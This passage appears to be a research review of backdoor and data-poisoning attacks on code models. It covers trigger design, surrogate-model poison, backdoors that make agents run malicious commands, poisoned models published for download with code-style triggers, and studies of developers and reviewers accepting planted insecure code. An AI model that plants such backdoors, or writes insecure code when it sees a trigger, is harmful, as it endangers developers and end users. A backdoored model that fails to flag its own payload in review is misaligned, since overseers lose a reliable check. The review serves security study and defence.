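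The near-constant count may therefore apply better to targeted attacks. Files that combine a particular company's name with encryption code are rare, so few clean files contradict the poison. Other people's secure encryption code might even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which adding clean data strengthened a backdoor. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the fine-tuning data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other prompts.

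They suggest that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the German goes with the task or the name, and that the clean examples indicate it goes with the name. In an attack on one company, secure code from everyone else could provide the same contrast. No one has tested this on code, however, and targeted data poisoning in 2021 heavily affected other developers' suggestions. An attacker also still needs some minimum number of poisoned examples. In another of their experiments, a model adopted a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers with 600 poisoned examples, but in only 7.7% with 100.

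### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Companies usually train a model further before release, often on people's preferences between answers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive a realistic version of this training, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

Their smaller tests favour the defender. Further clean pre-training slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. They also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia. A real company would have to be lucky to choose such examples, because they addressed exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted.

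The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from an older paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained backdoors into models, including one that inserted vulnerabilities into code, and found that the backdoors could survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Because the researchers installed the backdoors themselves, the study doesn't show whether an outsider could do so by planting files.

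Later training seems to work best against a backdoor when it covers the behaviour that the backdoor changes. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training on harmless answers deactivated a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), similar preference data had almost no effect on a backdoor that made a model run a malicious command. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to change how it handles file paths or encryption modes.

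Hu and colleagues ran the full test that Souly and colleagues had left for later. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands in a terminal. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. One trigger was a file path containing the name Anthropic, which a user might type without prompting from the attacker. With this trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, those figures were 1.8% and 10.5%.

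The two tests used different tasks, so the result may not be evidence against the idea that rare triggers are easier. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, where downloading a script is a plausible answer. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, so the payload had to replace a sensible response. An insecure encryption mode resembles the file-path case because it fits what the developer is doing. But clean web pages probably contain few examples that contradict the file-path trigger, while public code contains many secure encryption choices.

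The main experiment also used far more than a few hundred documents. The smallest dose Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 documents, and the main dose was 200 times as large, or about 500,000 documents of similar length. They tested doses below the main one only with the rare string and in single runs of the largest model. At 2,500 documents, the agent produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for a run at the full dose. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably caused gibberish. Making a model produce a specific command after later training therefore seems to take much more poison than making it produce gibberish straight after pre-training.

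Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger at low doses, and they leave vulnerabilities tailored to each codebase for future work. They also did not vary the size of the corpus, so their results can't show whether the number of planted documents or their share of the corpus matters for such payloads. To find out for coding assistants, researchers would have to plant the same few hundred insecure files in code corpora of several sizes and test the models after ordinary post-training.

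## What an attacker loses by not knowing the model

The attacker has to write her files without seeing the model that will learn from them. In the simplest attacks this hardly matters, because the files are ordinary-looking code and the company's own training turns them into behaviour. Each time the training program reaches a planted file $f$, it adjusts the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; f).$$

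Here $\ell$ is the loss on the file and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction makes the file's tokens more probable, including the payload after the trigger. This works for both Pythia and GPT-2. The company computes the gradient from weights that only it has, and the attacker never needs to see the gradient.

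### Poison computed from a model

Some attackers do use gradients, to tune the poison itself. Suppose $L$ is a loss that is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. She would like to know how a small change to her poison $P$ would affect $L$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta(D\cup P)}{\partial P}.$$

The first factor depends on the victim's architecture and weights, and the second on its training procedure and clean data $D$. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) notes that an attacker needs white-box access to compute such gradients correctly.

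An attacker without that access can do the calculation on a surrogate, a model of her own that stands in for the victim's, and hope that the poison transfers. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), Nelson and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues introduced surrogates to data poisoning. Transfer works best when the two models are similar. One measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient $g_s$ and the target's gradient $g_t$:

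$$R=\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}.$$

At $R=1$ the surrogate and the target imply the same change to the poison, and at $R=0$ the surrogate gives no guidance. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that good alignment mattered more for poisoning than a smooth surrogate. In some of its tests, poison computed on a surrogate worked better than poison computed on the target, because the search for good poison can get stuck on the target in cases where it doesn't on a smoother model. White-box results are therefore not a strict upper limit on how well poisoning can work. In image recognition, *Witches' Brew* (2020) reports that poison computed on one network caused the intended mistakes in networks with other architectures, with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned.

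An attacker who doesn't know the victim code model can still poison it effectively using a crude surrogate. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a small recurrent network to compute a separate trigger for each program, then used the triggers against three transformer models (CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5). The attack succeeded almost every time when the training data was unfiltered. However, the surrogate had been trained on the same clean dataset as the victim models.

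In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that the attacker's data matches the company's. Companies collect code from many sources, so the data will differ, and this makes computed triggers much less effective. Chang and colleagues changed how the surrogate model learns so that its triggers depend less on one dataset. When the attacker's data differed from the target's, their attack succeeded 80.1% of the time on average. This was 12.4% better than the best earlier attack of this kind, which implies a success rate of about 70% for that attack. Fixed triggers, which are the same in every program, transfer well without this change. Attackers compute triggers mainly to avoid detection, so an attacker with a poor surrogate loses stealth more than effectiveness.

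Computed triggers are of little use against a coding assistant anyway, because the attacker can't insert them into the developer's file.

Some attacks use knowledge that the attacker is assumed not to have. Ye and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the victim's parameters, yet their method screens possible triggers by how quickly the target model learns them. A real attacker would have to do this on a surrogate model. That might well work, since the attack succeeded in over 92% of cases on both CodeT5 and a 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder. But those tests poisoned 10% of the training data, 50 times the share that Aghakhani and colleagues used, and with that much poison a badly chosen trigger might have worked too.

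### What she still has to guess

Plain poisoning does not require knowing the architecture, but it depends on other facts about the company's training. An attacker can learn a few of these by using the product, as Schuster and colleagues did when they checked whether Deep TabNine used comments.

An attacker who doesn't know the model may have to guess how it splits code into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits `yaml`, the name of a file format, into `y` and `aml`, while another tokenizer might keep it whole. Aghakhani and colleagues prepared the TrojanPuzzle poison with the GPT-2 tokenizer, which both of their victim models also use. The SIMPLE attack should be less sensitive to a wrong guess.

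The attacker also has to guess which stage of training will use her files. Aghakhani and colleagues make the assumption, favourable to her, that they enter at fine-tuning, but the company training the model decides whether to use them for pre-training, fine-tuning, both or neither.

The size of the training set seems to matter less. Aghakhani and colleagues doubled their fine-tuning set to 160,000 files while keeping the same 160 poisoned ones. Averaged over the four weaknesses, attack@10 fell from 41.88% to 36.25% for SIMPLE and from 20.42% to 20.0% for TrojanPuzzle. In the path traversal trial, they used up to 240,000 files and again saw no significant difference. At least over this threefold range, the results agree with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant. An attacker can therefore be quite wrong about the size of the set without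 losing much.

A wrong guess about deduplication could ruin the attack. The 160 poisoned files were made from only 10 source files, each used 16 times. In the SIMPLE attack, the 16 versions of each file were plain duplicates, so a company that removed duplicates would have kept only 10 of the 160 poisoned files. Aghakhani and colleagues removed duplicates from their own collection only before they made the poison. They acknowledge that a filter for near-duplicates could catch such files, though they expect an attacker could get around it. They also suggest that using more source files and fewer copies of each might work better.

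### Surrogates that match the victim and surrogates that don't

An attacker who has already fixed the trigger and payload can also use a surrogate to choose which examples to poison. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, from October 2026, measures how much this help depends on knowing the victim's model. In its white-box setting, the surrogate has the same architecture, tokenizer, training configuration and training data as the victim. Each black-box test changes the architecture, the configuration (learning rate and batch size) or the amount of training data. The attacker may poison at most 1% of the training set.

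The researchers used three tasks. In *defect detection*, a model predicts whether a piece of C or C++ code contains a vulnerability, and the attacker wants it to label vulnerable code as safe. In *clone detection*, a model predicts whether two Java functions do the same thing, and the attacker wants it to miss the match. In *code repair*, a model rewrites a faulty Java function, and the attacker wants it to produce a fixed patch that contains an infinite loop.

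CodeBERT was the victim model in all three tasks, and CodeT5 was the second architecture. The researchers did not test mismatches for clone detection, and they varied the architecture only for defect detection. They poisoned 0.3% of the data for defect detection (65 examples) and 0.2% for code repair (93 examples).

The table shows the attack success rate on CodeBERT for two triggers. One replaces a number in the code with an equivalent calculation, and the other inserts a statement that never runs. In the first row, the attacker needs no surrogate because they pick the examples at random.

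| Surrogate used to choose the examples | Defect detection, rewritten number | Defect detection, inserted statement | Code repair, rewritten number | Code repair, inserted statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.41% | 89.56% | 56.28% | 57.76% |
| Same as the victim (white-box) | 67.78% | 93.52% | 72.99% | 84.76% |
| Different architecture | 64.83% | 91.18% | not tested | not tested |
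| Very different configuration | 64.44% | 92.56% | 73.00% | 89.03% |
| Half of the victim's data | 70.73% | 86.19% | 64.72% | 91.02% |
| A quarter of the victim's data | 77.95% | 94.95% | 64.13% | 93.29% |

Using a surrogate with the wrong architecture lowered the attacker's success rate by 3.0 percentage points with one trigger and 2.3 with the other. These losses are small relative to her total success rate but large relative to the gain from using a surrogate. With the rewritten number as the trigger, a perfect surrogate raised her success rate 7.4 points above random choice, and the wrong architecture removed 40% of that gain.

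Differences this small may be chance. Each result with a surrogate averages only three runs, and results for the same setting often varied by several points between runs. Half of the 14 mismatched results in the table equal or exceed the white-box result for the same task and trigger. In the strangest result, the attacker reached 77.95% with a quarter of the victim's data, ten points more than with all of it. The researchers doubt that a lucky sample explains this, because the other selection methods drew on the same sample and showed no comparable rise. They don't settle on another explanation.

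The defect-detection figures also make poisoning look more effective than it is. CodeBERT is poor at this task, and without any poison it already labelled as safe 58.13% of the vulnerable code that contained the rewritten number. Random poisoning raised that by about two percentage points and white-box selection by about ten. The code-repair figures don't have this problem, because an unpoisoned model would almost never write the attacker's exact patch.

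The attack's success depended far more on which model was the victim than on what the attacker knew about it. With the rewritten number and randomly chosen examples, the attack on defect detection succeeded 60.41% of the time against CodeBERT and 89.00% against CodeT5. Part of that gap may come from how often each model errs without poisoning. Still, knowing the architecture would mostly have helped this attacker predict the success rate, and would have raised it only slightly.

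### Planting more instead of knowing more

An attacker who doesn't know the model can plant more poisoned examples instead. In defect detection with the rewritten number, adding 44 examples raised the share of poison from 0.3% to 0.5% and brought random choice to 84.51%, compared with 67.78% for a white-box attacker using the smaller share. In code repair, 23 more examples brought random choice to 84.57% with the rewritten number and 97.90% with the inserted statement, compared with 72.99% and 84.76% for the white-box attacker using fewer. The white-box attacker stayed ahead only in defect detection with the inserted statement, by less than a point.

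Knowing the model helps an attacker most when they can poison very little of the data. When 0.1% of the defect-detection data (21 examples) was poisoned, random selection raised the success of the inserted statement by only 3.9 points over an unpoisoned model, while white-box selection raised it by 14.0 points.

An attacker who can publish a repository with hundreds of files rarely has to keep the number of poisoned examples very small. She has more to gain from getting extra files past deduplication than from identifying the architecture. Knowing the architecture matters more to an attacker who has to get each change past a project's maintainer, because every additional example is another chance to be caught.

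### Holding part of the victim's data

The "black-box" attacker in these tests knows a great deal. She still has all of the victim's training data when her surrogate has the wrong architecture or configuration, and her surrogate has the right architecture and configuration when she has only a quarter of the data.

The assumption that an attacker holds part of the training data is realistic if a company fine-tunes on a published dataset, because she can download the same files. It is only partly realistic for a closed commercial assistant. Much of the training data is public code, so a large collection from GitHub would probably overlap with it. But she couldn't tell which files the company had kept after filtering and deduplication, and she would have none of the internal code and recorded editing sessions that a company like GitHub also uses.

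A random quarter of the real training set has roughly the same mixture of projects and styles as the whole, but a collection the attacker gathers herself may not, even if it overlaps with the training set. The tests by Chang and colleagues are closer to her position because they used different datasets for the attacker and the target model.

Plain poisoning requires much less. The attacker needs enough public code to see what usually surrounds the trigger, and the attacks by Aghakhani and colleagues worked even though none of that code came from the victim's repositories.

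### Classification, repair and completion

None of the experiments with surrogate code models tested code completion. Yang and colleagues had models describe functions and predict their names. Ye and colleagues covered classification, translation, repair and description. The October 2026 study used code repair and two classification tasks in which the model only chooses between two answers. Repair is closer to an assistant's work because the model writes code. But the attacker in that study wants the same patch every time, whereas a poisoned assistant has to fit its payload into an unfamiliar program.

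The attacker in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* also delivers the trigger herself, for example in a pull request that the model will examine. This suits an attack on an automated code reviewer better than an attack on the suggestions other developers receive. The models are also small. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters, about a third as many as the smaller CodeGen model in the TrojanPuzzle experiments. The researchers list completion models and larger models as future work.

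The 2021 and 2023 studies of code completion show that an attacker can poison a model without computing anything from its weights. Neither study compared this attacker with one who knew the model, so the few points that an attacker lost by using a mismatched surrogate in defect detection can't be applied to coding assistants. The ECB attack of 2021 worked on GPT-2 but not on Pythia, which suggests that an attacker who guesses wrong about the model could lose much more.

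## Whether developers accept poisoned suggestions

Aghakhani and colleagues assumed that developers would accept a poisoned assistant's suggestions with little checking. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by giving professional developers a poisoned assistant, without telling them it was poisoned, and checking the code they handed in.

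### Thirty developers and a poisoned model

Oh and colleagues ran the experiment with CodeGen, not ChatGPT as the paper's title suggests. They used the TrojanPuzzle method to poison a version with 6.1 billion parameters and connected it to the editor VS Code. Ten developers used it as a completion tool, which offers the next piece of code as they type. Another ten used it as a generation tool, which writes a whole snippet from a request in English. The remaining ten had no AI tool. People in all three groups searched the web for examples.

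The developers came from three companies and had ten years of programming experience on average. They had to complete three tasks in Python:

- Encrypt users' social security numbers. The poisoned model suggested ECB mode and a fixed key written into the program, which lets anyone who reads the code decrypt the data.
- Fetch student records from a database. The model suggested pasting the user's text straight into the SQL command, which allows SQL injection.
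- Find a website's IP address by running a system command. The model suggested an option that lets an attacker append commands of their own to the website's name.

The triggers were ordinary terms that developers would use in any request for such code. The table shows how many developers in each group handed in insecure code and, in brackets, the share who had taken it from the poisoned tool.

| Insecure choice | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
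| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| ECB mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

With the generation tool, 70% to 90% of developers accepted the payload, depending on the task. They typically typed a short request, skimmed the answer and checked that the code ran. Four of the ten developers weren't confident that they understood the code they submitted. One developer refused the payload because he doubted that the tool worked, and said he would happily have used its code otherwise.

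Only 30% to 40% of developers took the payload from the completion tool, partly because they saw it less often. Most first looked for an example on the web, and when they pasted a complete snippet into the editor, the tool made no suggestion. Others typed code from a web page and ignored suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write. The chance that a developer keeps a payload once it appears must therefore be higher than 30% to 40%.

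The completion tool could still cause harm when a developer ran into an error. One developer had chosen CBC, a safer encryption mode than ECB, but switched to ECB when the tool suggested it while he was fixing an unrelated error.

### What developers write without the tool

In the database task, nine of the ten developers with the generation tool used the poisoned query. Nine of the ten without a tool also wrote code open to SQL injection, and the tenth avoided it by accident while fixing errors. This suggests that about nine of the developers with the tool would have written vulnerable code even without the poisoning, so the number of accepted payloads is not a good measure of how many vulnerable programs the poisoning caused.

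The harm that poisoning adds is the share of developers whose code ends up with the vulnerability minus the share whose code would have had it anyway. If the group without a tool is the baseline, the difference for the generation tool is 69 percentage points for ECB mode, 56 for the fixed key, 50 for command injection and zero for SQL injection. For the completion tool, it is 19 for ECB mode, 36 for the fixed key, 30 for command injection and minus 10 for SQL injection. Developers readily accept a payload that copies a very common mistake, but it may add little to the number of vulnerable programs.

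The study had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, which would have been a better baseline. Unpoisoned models make some of the same suggestions, as GPT-2 did with ECB in the 2021 study. Some of the 69 points may therefore come from using a weak assistant instead of reading documentation, and the experiment can't show how many.

Groups of ten are also small enough for chance to affect the results. If eight of ten people accept a payload, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. In an exact test on the published counts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the generation tool and no tool about 0.6% of the time for ECB mode, 1% for the fixed key and 7% for command injection. None of the completion tool's gaps is large enough to rule out chance. Oh and colleagues report much stronger evidence of an overall difference between the three groups ($p<0.0005$),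 but their test treats 118 outcomes as independent even though each developer contributed up to four.

### Security specialists

Twelve of the developers, four in each group, worked mainly in cybersecurity, but they were no better overall at rejecting payloads. Each developer with a poisoned tool had four chances to accept a payload. The eight specialists with poisoned tools accepted 20 of 32, and the twelve others accepted 26 of 48.

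The totals combine results that differed between the two tools. With the generation tool, specialists accepted 11 of 16 payloads and non-specialists accepted 22 of 24. With the completion tool, specialists accepted 9 of 16 and non-specialists only 4 of 24. Oh and colleagues think the non-specialists did well with the completion tool because they relied on web examples, which happened to be secure. With so few participants, the specialists' poor result may also be due to who happened to be in the group.

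In interviews, most specialists said they knew about the security problems in general, though many were unfamiliar with secure cryptography. They had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. One said he was too rushed to check whether his code was secure.

Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people online, nearly 90% of them students, although most had done some paid programming. Only 18.5% could find the flaw in a short piece of AES code. Of those who answered a follow-up email, 91.9% had not heard of poisoning attacks, but the researchers don't say how many answered, so the figure is hard to interpret. The laboratory results suggest that general awareness of a threat may not help much.

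Developers' stated trust did not match their behaviour. In the survey, 50.8% said they often or always trusted completion tools, compared with 12.2% for generation tools. In the laboratory, however, developers accepted far more payloads from the generation tool than from the completion tool. The two studies had different participants, and many survey respondents were thinking of IntelliSense, VS Code's standard completion feature, which mostly lists names the editor finds using fixed rules. Still, developers who say they distrust generated code may use it when it runs and a deadline is close.

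### How far the laboratory resembles work

The experiment favoured the attacker because nobody reviewed the code, whereas in a company a colleague or a scanner might catch ECB mode before release. The tasks were also short, unrelated to the participants' jobs, and paid $12, so participants had less reason to be careful than they would with their employer's product. Although Oh and colleagues asked them to imagine that they were responsible for the application, this probably made them only a little more careful.

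The researchers recruited participants from three companies they had worked with or had personal connections to. This sample can't represent developers in general, but it isn't obvious whether recruiting this way raised or lowered acceptance of poisoned suggestions.

CodeGen dates from 2022 and is much weaker than current assistants. Developers who are used to good suggestions may check them less, so the study may underestimate acceptance today. The developer who refused code because he doubted the tool provides slight evidence for this. But people may also have become warier since then, or may ask a second assistant to check the first.

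There seems to be no direct replication with a newer model. The closest follow-up is *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), in which 76 freelance developers completed a password-storage task, with a manipulated ChatGPT in three of the four conditions. The study tested whether security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and official guidelines change what developers do, so it addresses possible remedies more than the basic rate of acceptance.

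### Studies of ordinary assistants

More studies have examined developers' use of unpoisoned assistants. Aghakhani and colleagues based their assumption of "little vetting" on one of these. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and 14 to work without it.

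In the encryption task, about half of the participants with the assistant wrote an insecure solution, for example one that used a trivial cipher or an unsafe mode, compared with 14% of those without it. Participants with the assistant also did worse at signing messages, restricting access to a folder and writing a database query. Yet on average they rated their answers as more secure than the other group rated its own.

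The evidence from Perry and colleagues is weaker than their abstract suggests. When they combined all the tasks and controlled for security training, student status and programming experience, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The study also shows that participants rejected most of the assistant's outputs. In the encryption task, those without security experience copied 22.4% of outputs and those with it copied 9.2%. These rates are much lower than the 70% to 90% in Oh and colleagues' experiment, mainly because the two studies measure different things. For example, a person who asks five times and copies only the last answer has a copying rate of 20% but still submits the assistant's code.

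Both studies found that developers check whether code works much more carefully than whether it is secure. One participant in Perry and colleagues' study received a signing function that lacked an import, fixed it, wrote tests, and submitted the insecure result once the tests passed. "Little vetting" fairly describes how people check security, but not how they check function. This gap benefits an attacker whose payload runs correctly, as ECB mode does.

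The two studies found very different rates of SQL injection vulnerabilities among participants working without an AI assistant. In Oh and colleagues' study, 90% of these professionals wrote vulnerable database code. Perry and colleagues report the rate as 7% in their text and 21% in their table. The tasks and languages differed, but a more likely reason for the gap is that Perry and colleagues had told participants the problems were about security. The harm a given payload adds could therefore vary greatly between workplaces.

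Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C over two weeks, some with a Codex assistant. Students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Perry and colleagues also found no large difference in their C task, so the two studies' results may differ mostly because of the kind of code tested. C programmers make many memory errors unaided, so an assistant that makes similar errors makes little difference. But 36% of the bugs in the assisted group came from the assistant's suggestions, so these students too accepted flawed code.

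Later studies of Copilot have had mixed results. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), with 25 participants, found a security benefit only on the more complex problem. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 freelance professionals write Java code for secure connections and for access to a Gmail account. Each did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without it. On the Gmail task, Copilot raised the share who produced working code from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23. It made no significant difference to security. No solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though all the participants knew that the researchers would assess security.

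Only two of the 44 participants asked Copilot about security on their own initiative. One of them asked for a security review of working code, received useful recommendations and didn't change the code.

"Fully secure" is a strict standard, because a single omission fails it. The results for the TLS protocol are more relevant to poisoning. Eighteen of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it chose an outdated version or left the version unspecified, so an attacker who planted this mistake could have caused few additional cases.

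### When an agent writes the whole change

In all these experiments, a person decided what to do with each piece of code. Coding agents now write entire changes across several files and submit them as pull requests. A developer who asks for a feature may not see the line that sets an encryption mode until review, and may miss it even then.

The 2023 results suggest that using an agent instead of a completion tool helps the attacker. Participants with the completion tool accepted fewer payloads largely because they found their own examples and chose an approach before the tool made a suggestion. Developers who use an agent usually skip that step. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has run the same experiment with a poisoned agent. An agent that reads current documentation could also restore some of the lost protection.

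Unpoisoned agents already produce plenty of insecure code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, describes several benchmarks that test both function and security. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that functioned correctly. On SusVibes, which uses tasks from real repositories, most of the agents' functionally correct solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. As in the SQL task, planted flaws would add to a large number of accidental ones.

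That makes review more important, and there is some evidence that reviewers can't keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

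The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one reviewer comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, as before.

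If 11% of the pull requests went without human review at the start and 32% of 3.1 times as many did at the end, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment also rose, by about two thirds, so people were reviewing at least as much in total. But their work was spread over far more code, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

Reviewers did not approve AI-written changes more readily than other changes. Among changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to receive human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The lower review coverage was a problem for all code at the company.

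The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but note that it can miss defects and security incidents. It provides almost no evidence about planted code, because developers undo changes that break something, and a program with a weak encryption mode keeps working.

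This is one unusual company, with no limit on spending for AI tools and a public target for output. Other companies may have kept more human review or produced less code that needs it.

### Whether automated review makes up for it

At the company, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. Whether this offsets the loss of human review depends on how often each kind of review catches a payload.

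Suppose a human review with a comment catches it with probability $h$, an automated review catches it with probability $a$, and silent approvals catch nothing. If the two kinds of review succeed or fail independently, the chance that a payload survives was

$$(1-0.39h)(1-0.19a)$$

at the start and

$$(1-0.21h)(1-0.84a)$$

at the end. With $h=50\%$, the two are equal when $a$ is about 15%. Automated review could therefore be much less reliable than a person and still compensate, simply because it covers so many more changes. If it caught half of the payloads, the chance of survival would fall from 73% to 52%. If it caught none, the chance would rise from about 80% to 90%.

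No study has measured $a$ for poisoned code, but Mousavi and colleagues provide a hint. They reopened 38 of their participants' Copilot sessions and asked Copilot to review the code and improve its security. In the task on secure connections, it corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified protocol versions, the only program that trusted every certificate, and 42% of the programs that failed to check the server's name. In the Gmail task, it did not mention three of the security measures that every program lacked.

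ECB mode and SSLv3 resemble the mistakes that Copilot corrected well, so an automated reviewer would probably catch the 2021 payloads often enough to make up for the missing human comments, if asked to look for security problems. It would do worse against a vulnerability caused by leaving something out.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is independent of the assistant, but a company may well use the same model for both jobs. If poisoned training data makes the model suggest ECB mode in a certain context, it may also fail to flag ECB mode when it reviews code in that context, and $a$ could be close to zero for that payload. Reviewing with another vendor's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since both models may have been trained on the same public repositories. Nobody appears to have tested whether a poisoned model detects its own payload. A scanner with fixed rules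 avoids the problem because it doesn't learn from public code.

Towards the end of He and colleagues' study, the company began letting its AI reviewer approve some pull requests automatically. The AI reviewer could then be the only check for a payload before those changes reached the product, unless the developer who submitted the change had read it first.

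## Attacks that bypass the training corpus

An attacker who wants insecure code in other people's software can poison a model herself and offer it for download, or leave poisoned code where an assistant will find it while answering a request. Neither attack requires a company to collect her files and train on them, so she avoids the filtering and deduplication that a planted training file has to get through. But she has to persuade someone to install her model, or get her code into the sources that an assistant uses.

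### A poisoned model offered for download

In 2021, attackers needed a position inside an autocompleter's supply chain to poison its model directly, and these attacks were generally stronger than data poisoning. Today, several companies publish the weights of capable code models, and anyone can fine-tune one and upload the result to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. This gives an attacker the same control over the model, but not over who uses it.

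*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on this practice. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and advertises it as a secure assistant for Python. She knows the architecture, weights and training settings because she chose them, and she can use as many poisoned examples as she likes. For one weakness, the researchers used 19,846 training examples, half of them poisoned. But the attacker can't change the developer's prompt, so the trigger has to be something already in the developer's code.

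Tran and colleagues use code style, the layout of a program's text, as a trigger. Many programmers leave layout to an automatic formatter, which changes line breaks and spaces without changing what the program does. The researchers found that 68% of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub enforce a style, counting only those that contain code and accept contributions. Their main trigger is the style of Yapf, a formatter from Google. A developer who uses Yapf unknowingly supplies the trigger in every file, and an attacker can learn which style someone uses from their public repositories.

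Targeting a coding style reaches a group of developers, so it is less precise than targeting a single company. The attacker also has to choose between reach and reliability. Of the five Python styles tested, Yapf gave the best results because its layout is the most distinctive, but it isn't necessarily the most widely used.

### The objective and the results

The attacker looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

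$$\max_{\theta}\;\Pr[V=1\mid S=s]\;+\;\Pr[V=0\mid S\neq s].$$

Here $S$ is the style of the developer's code and $s$ is the trigger style. $V$ is 1 if the completed program contains the chosen weakness and 0 otherwise. The first term is the share of completions with the weakness among developers who use the trigger style, and the second is the share without it among everyone else.

The attacker needs both terms. A model that always writes vulnerable code scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while a perfectly secure model scores 0 and 1, so each has a total of 1. If $a$ is the rate of vulnerable code in the trigger style and $b$ is the rate in other styles, the total is

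$$a+(1-b)=1+(a-b),$$

and maximising it means making the gap between the two rates as wide as possible.

A data poisoner usually wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. This objective also rewards the model for writing more secure code than the original does for everyone outside the target group. In the path traversal trial, the original model wrote vulnerable code for 29.3% of the generated test prompts without the trigger, compared with 12.8% for the poisoned model. A developer who compared the security of both models on unformatted code would have preferred the poisoned one.

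Most of the experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which is far larger than the models in the 2021 and 2023 studies. The table shows how often the original and poisoned models wrote vulnerable code for two of the five weaknesses. CWE-20 is improper input validation, where a program uses outside data without checking it properly, and CWE-89 is SQL injection.

| Weakness and test prompts | With the trigger (original → poisoned) | Without the trigger (original → poisoned) |
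| --- | --- | --- |
| CWE-20, generated programs | 1.9% → 94.9% | 1.6% → 3.2% |
| CWE-20, relevant real scripts | 3.4% → 90.9% | 3.4% → 5.8% |
| CWE-20, random real scripts | 0.3% → 46.8% | 0.0% → 1.4% |
| CWE-89, generated programs | 10.4% → 67.2% | 19.1% → 25.3% |
| CWE-89, relevant real scripts | 4.2% → 35.3% | 3.0% → 1.1% |
| CWE-89, random real scripts | 0.0% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

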